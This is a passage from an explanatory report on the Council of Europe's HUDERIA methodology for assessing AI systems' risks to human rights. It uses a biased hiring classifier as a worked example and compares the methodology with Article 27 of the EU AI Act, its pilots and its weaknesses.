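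The harm could also grow over time. A rejected applicant gains no work experience and so looks weaker the following year. If the agency retrains the classifier on its own past decisions, earlier rejections make later ones more likely.

### The mitigation plan

Once it has rated the harms, the team draws up a plan to deal with them, giving priority to the most severe and most probable. Delay can also make harm harder to reverse, so the agency should deal first with applications for posts it is about to fill.

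The Methodology suggests a "mitigation hierarchy" of four kinds of measure, in order of preference.

| Measure | Purpose | At the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Change the system or its use at the outset so that the harm does not occur | Use the classifier only to sort applications by occupation, and leave selection to caseworkers |
| Mitigate | Reduce the harm | Remove job gaps from the data, and have caseworkers read every application marked for rejection |
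| Restore | Return people to their earlier situation or an equivalent one | Reopen the application and consider the person for a comparable contract |
| Compensate | Make up for harm when the other measures are neither possible nor effective | Pay for lost earnings |

The first two matter most before launch, while restoration and compensation apply once people have been harmed. The agency may need several at once, for example reopening old applications while it corrects the classifier. In its 2024 press notice, the Council of Europe also gave the example of biased hiring software and suggested adjusting the algorithm or adding human oversight.

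To define success, the agency needs to set targets in its plan for both the total number of errors and the difference in error rates between groups. It could remove the disparity by making the classifier worse for everyone else, which would help nobody. Reducing the error rate for minority applicants to 3% would also remove the disparity and would prevent 30 wrong rejections a year, but the agency would still wrongly reject 300 people.

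Legal obligations prevent the agency from paying compensation instead of ending unlawful discrimination, and national and international law determine which remedies applicants have. The Methodology adds practical considerations, such as whether existing complaint procedures cover AI systems and whether people receive information they can use. Applicants cannot contest a ranking if they do not know that software produced it. The agency could disclose its use of the classifier, give reasons in plain language, and offer a review by a caseworker before it fills the post.

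This element should end with a description of the measures, the people responsible for them and a plan for monitoring. The Methodology includes a simple four-column form for recording the area of concern, the harm, the result of the assessment and the response. The team can also return to the zero questions at this stage. If it has consulted applicants, it knows much more than it did at triage and may decide not to use the classifier.

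### Iterative review

An assessment can become outdated even if nobody changes the system. The Council of Europe recommends planning reviews for every phase until the system is retired, with more frequent reviews when conditions change quickly. It sets no fixed interval and leaves users to decide what triggers a new assessment.

Some triggers for a review come from the system and the organisation that runs it, such as new data, a different model, integration with other software, a security weakness or a harmful incident. Others come from outside, such as a new law, a different way of recording data or a change in people's behaviour. The agency might need a review after it redesigns its application form, or after applicants start using chatbots to write their applications, because the classifier was trained on a different kind of document.

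A new use also calls for an updated or repeated assessment under item B.6.7. Its example is a face recognition system built for identity checks and later used to find petty criminals at a concert. The agency would face the same issue if it used its ranking to allocate places on training courses.

To find out whether its changes have worked, the agency needs evidence about the people it rejected. Suppose caseworkers reread a random 100 of the 1,000 minority applications each year. They would expect to find six wrong rejections if the error rate were still 6%, and three if it had fallen to 3%. But even at 3%, they would find six or more by chance in about one year in twelve, so one small sample could not reliably show whether the problem remained. Rereading all 1,000 would give a more reliable answer, but would take up some of the time the agency had hoped to save by using the classifier.

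## How has the methodology been used since, and what are its weaknesses?

An agency that followed these steps in mid-2026 had detailed tools for only the first of the four elements. The CAI had planned to adopt the remaining lists and tools of the HUDERIA Model in 2025, but it finished only the COBRA Resources before its mandate ended.

### The unfinished Model

Delegates began in May 2025 with Resources E, the descriptions of rights and related concerns, and had only a first exchange on the risk-factor questions in Resources A, B and C. According to the Council of Europe's report of that meeting, the EU delegation wanted the questions to cover only risk assessment and leave mitigation for later stages. It also asked for clearer wording that non-experts could use. Fifteen delegations, including the EU, the United States and Japan, expressed interest in a workshop to streamline the drafts.

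The CAI adopted Resources A, B, C, E and F at its last plenary, on 3-5 November 2025, again as a non-binding tool *sui generis*. It adopted no Resource D, and neither the Council of Europe's meeting report nor its list of decisions explains why. The committee may have dropped a resource, merged it with another or postponed it.

On 25 February 2026, the ministers' deputies "took note" of the Resources in a one-sentence decision (Council of Europe, *HUDERIA Model*, 2026). A web notice of the same day announced that the ministers had "approved" them (Council of Europe, *HUDERIA Model*, 2026). The Council's web page on HUDERIA uses the same loose verb for the Methodology.

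CDNET took over the rest of the Model and divided it into five components. The table shows its progress by the end of June 2026.

| Component | Progress |
|---|---|
| 1. Stakeholder engagement | Members examined a draft in April and asked for a revision |
| 2. Roles and responsibilities | Members discussed a paper and planned to adopt a text at the next plenary |
| 3. Procurement guidelines | A working group met on 9 June |
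| 4. Report on interoperability with other frameworks | A working group met on 22 June |
| 5. Templates and workflow | Members postponed it until the other components were further along |

CDNET scheduled its next plenary for 21-23 October 2026. The Council of Europe's *Meetings of the CDNET* lists that session but not its decisions, so it does not show whether the committee adopted Component 2. It also omits a second procurement meeting that CDNET had planned for mid-September, which may mean the group postponed it. The third plenary is due in April 2027.

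### Training and pilots

Most of the recorded activity since the adoption has been training. The first HUDERIA Academy, held in Strasbourg on 16-18 June 2025, brought together about 90 people from justice ministries, ombudsperson institutions, data protection authorities, security services and parliaments. The Council of Europe reported positive initial feedback and noted that several delegations first learned of the methodology there. The Academy therefore made HUDERIA better known, but positive feedback from trainees is little evidence that the methodology finds risks other methods miss.

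A two-day "HUDERIA Platform" followed. Its organisers wanted to hear from companies, particularly small and medium-sized developers, whether the method was practical. In September 2025, participants at a pilot workshop in Bucharest applied it to a cybercrime scenario. Morgan Briggs of the Alan Turing Institute told the CAI that the participants had examined risk factors in data collection, the model's behaviour and dealings with stakeholders.

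The second HUDERIA Platform met in Strasbourg on 12-13 February 2026. According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance*, participants discussed the usability of the COBRA Resources, complaint mechanisms, a planned online tool and an assessment of private companies' needs. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The rule lets companies speak more frankly, but it also keeps outsiders from learning which companies found a given question unworkable.

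The first academy for local authorities took place in Paris on 17-19 November 2026. The Council of Europe's *Newsroom* reports that teams from 20 local and regional authorities in 18 countries took part and called for continued support. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Local Authorities* gives the organisers' target as 30 to 40 trained specialists, or one or two for each authority. The organisers also planned to test the method on a single local use of AI and draw lessons for adapting it. A further academy, on health, was in preparation with the OECD in the spring.

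Ukraine's pilot came closest to ordinary use. The country's Ministry of Digital Transformation tried HUDERIA with companies in its "sandbox", a programme in which AI and blockchain start-ups work with officials while developing their products. Olha Osinska, who heads the sandbox, presented the pilot to the CAI in November 2025. Experts from other ministries, including health and education, advise the companies as needed, and the ministry learns which problems the companies face. The Council of Europe's summary of her presentation contains no figures. To judge the pilot, a reader would need to know at least how many start-ups completed an assessment, how long it took, and what they changed in their products as a result.

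Some organisations have apparently adopted HUDERIA on their own initiative. When CDNET considered applications for observer status in April 2026, several applicants described it as a model they "use, implement, or draw inspiration from", according to the Council of Europe's minutes. The minutes do not identify these applicants or separate full assessments from borrowed ideas, and applicants had a reason to praise the committee's work. At the same meeting, South Korea and Egypt, also seeking observer status, stressed the value of aligning national approaches with international models such as HUDERIA.

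None of these accounts includes results for a system in use. The Council of Europe's Directorate of Internal Oversight is evaluating the organisation's work on AI, including the Framework Convention, HUDERIA and other non-binding standards, monitoring, and training. The Council still listed the evaluation as ongoing in early November 2026. The directorate is separate from the committee that wrote HUDERIA but part of the same organisation. The evaluation is meant to guide the Council's future work on AI, so it is more likely to show whether officials find the method relevant than whether assessed systems do less harm.

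A smaller experiment could fill part of this gap. An academy could give 20 teams the same case, have them rate it independently, and publish the spread of their ratings. Wide disagreement would show that the result depends heavily on who does the assessment. Close agreement would weaken the complaint that HUDERIA assessments cannot be compared, though it would not prove the ratings right.

### How does HUDERIA compare with Article 27 of the EU's AI Act?

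Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some organisations that use AI systems in their work ("deployers") to carry out a "fundamental rights impact assessment", whether or not they use HUDERIA.

| | HUDERIA | Article 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Nobody | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance |
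| Systems | Any AI system | High-risk uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
| Subject | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Fundamental rights |
| Timing | The system's whole life | Before first use, with updates when relevant facts change |
| Notification | None | Results go to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act |

The employment agency would fall under Article 27 because it is a public body and Annex III includes recruitment. A private recruitment firm that used the same classifier for private employers would not, although other parts of the Act would still apply to it and it could use HUDERIA just as the agency could.

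Under Article 27, the agency would have to describe how it will use the classifier, for how long and how often. It would also have to identify the people likely to be affected and the harms they face, and set out its arrangements for human oversight and complaints. A thorough HUDERIA assessment would supply most of this. The agency would still have to notify the authority of the assessment, using a template that the EU's AI Office is responsible for developing, and enter a summary of its findings in an EU database. It would not need the authority's prior approval, whereas some civil society groups had wanted HUDERIA to require such approval from an outside body.

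The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026. Italy told the CAI in early November 2025 that it was working towards that deadline. Later that month the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for Annex III uses. A public body planning a purchase can check the Act's current consolidated text before relying on either date.

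### Voluntary use and self-assessment

HUDERIA is voluntary, and the organisations with the most to hide have the least reason to use it. Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law had asked for mandatory assessments before the CAI began its work, but governments have not moved in that direction. The Council of Europe records that delegations at the November 2025 plenary again recalled the Model's "non-binding and inspirational character". In June 2026, however, CDNET called the Model its "principal operational instrument" for giving effect to the Convention, a binding treaty (Council of Europe, *Comments on Congress of Local and Regional Authorities Recommendation 546 (2026)*, 2026).

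Because HUDERIA is voluntary, countries that would reject a compulsory method may still adopt it. Governments can also require their own suppliers to use it, which makes the unfinished procurement guidelines more important than their place in the list suggests. But purchasing rules would apply only to suppliers to the public sector, so they would not affect the private recruitment firm.

Making HUDERIA compulsory would not settle who checks the answers, so it would not prevent the bad-faith assessments that the same two organisations had warned about. One reply is that national law should provide the outside check, and Article 26 of the Framework Convention requires each party to have effective oversight mechanisms. In April 2026, the Council's Congress of Local and Regional Authorities, which represents local government, asked more specifically for national supervisory bodies, standards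 or mechanisms to support continuous auditing and review of local AI systems. CDNET welcomed the recommendation.

This reply holds only if the supervisory body sees the assessments, and HUDERIA does not require users to submit them to anyone. A government could add that requirement, and it should cover assessments that end at triage, because a team acting in bad faith would find it easiest to stop there.

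### Thresholds and consultation

Without a threshold for "significant" risk, a team that wants to avoid the rest of the assessment can easily defend stopping at triage. This objection is an inference from the adopted text, and a reasonable answer is that a fixed list of high-risk uses is easier to apply but misses harmful systems that are not on it. For example, a city might use AI to decide which streets to repair first, based on complaints sent through an app. If residents of poorer districts send fewer complaints, their streets will wait longer. Annex III probably does not cover this system, but COBRA's questions about data and past discrimination could reveal the problem.

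An organisation can keep this breadth and still limit its own discretion by setting a threshold before it looks at any particular system. For example, the employment agency could decide to continue past triage whenever the error rate for a protected group is more than 1.5 times the rate for everyone else. Its classifier, with error rates of 6% and 3%, would exceed that threshold however short the contracts were. The agency would need other rules for harms that error rates do not measure.

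Consultation raises a similar difficulty, because the team that built or bought the system decides whether to consult anyone. Requiring consultation on every system would waste people's time on tools such as spelling checkers. Article 27 of the EU AI Act does not require deployers to consult affected people either, and HUDERIA gives much fuller guidance on how to consult them.

CDNET members asked for improvements to that guidance in April 2026. According to the Council of Europe, they wanted more attention to people a system affects indirectly, and stakeholder feedback at every stage. At the employment agency, those indirectly affected might include the families of rejected applicants, or residents who depend on the services the new employees provide. Better guidance will not help any of them if the agency ends the assessment at triage.

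### The burden on small organisations

Complexity is the best-documented criticism of the method since its adoption. The EU delegation raised the issue in May 2025, and in April 2026 CDNET members stressed that HUDERIA had to be practical for small and medium-sized enterprises. *The Council of Europe Expert Group*, a note by RegHorizon, a consultancy whose managing partner joined an expert meeting in Strasbourg, lists simpler tools and a shared vocabulary among the priorities. The note incorrectly expands COBRA as "Context-Based Research Assessment".

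The Council of Europe acknowledged in its call for applications to the Paris academy that many smaller municipalities also have gaps in their capacity to understand and govern AI. The Congress recommended that they form consortia and share what they learn. Towns that buy the same product could then split the cost of one expert, but each would still have to consider its own residents and procedures.

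COBRA alone has 34 questions about risk factors. If a small company spent an average of two hours on each, it would need 68 hours, or nearly two working weeks, before it began mapping the effects on rights. The team needs the answers to decide whether it can stop, so triage saves time only on the later steps. For a low-risk product, COBRA could therefore be most of the work.

Suppliers and customers could reduce the burden by dividing the work. A supplier could answer the 16 questions on design and development once and give the answers to every customer, so each customer would only have to answer the 18 on the setting and deployment. The supplier would have to disclose known weaknesses, such as a lack of minority applicants in the training data, and update its answers when it changed the product. Component 2, on roles and responsibilities, is the obvious place to set out this division.

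The planned online tool could also help by showing users only the questions relevant to them. The secretariat proposed a feasibility study for it in November 2025, and delegations supported further work. But CDNET plans to work last on Component 5, the templates and workflow that a company without specialist staff would probably need most.

### General-purpose models and agents

HUDERIA best suits a system with one purpose and one setting, like the agency's classifier. A general-purpose model has neither until someone puts it to use. Its developer knows how it was trained but cannot foresee every use, while the agency knows its applicants but may know little about the training data. This objection too is an inference from the text. The answer is to assess each use separately, which the Methodology's emphasis on context supports. Separate assessments work less well for a flaw that appears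 in every product built on the same model, because hundreds of deployers might each record a small local problem and none could see its full extent.

Scoping is harder for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps and choose some of those steps themselves, because the team cannot list every action in advance. Suppose the agency replaces its classifier with an agent that reads applications, writes to applicants for missing documents and books interviews. The team can list the agent's permissions, such as which files it may open and whether it may close an application when the applicant doesn't reply. It can then assess the worst realistic use of each permission and withdraw any whose risk it cannot justify.

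Iterative review covers a change of model only if the agency knows about it. A supplier could update the model behind the agent overnight, and applicants with unusual careers might start receiving more requests for documents than others. The agency would need a contract that requires notice of updates, gives it access to logs of the agent's actions, and lets it return to the earlier version while it repeats the affected parts of the assessment.
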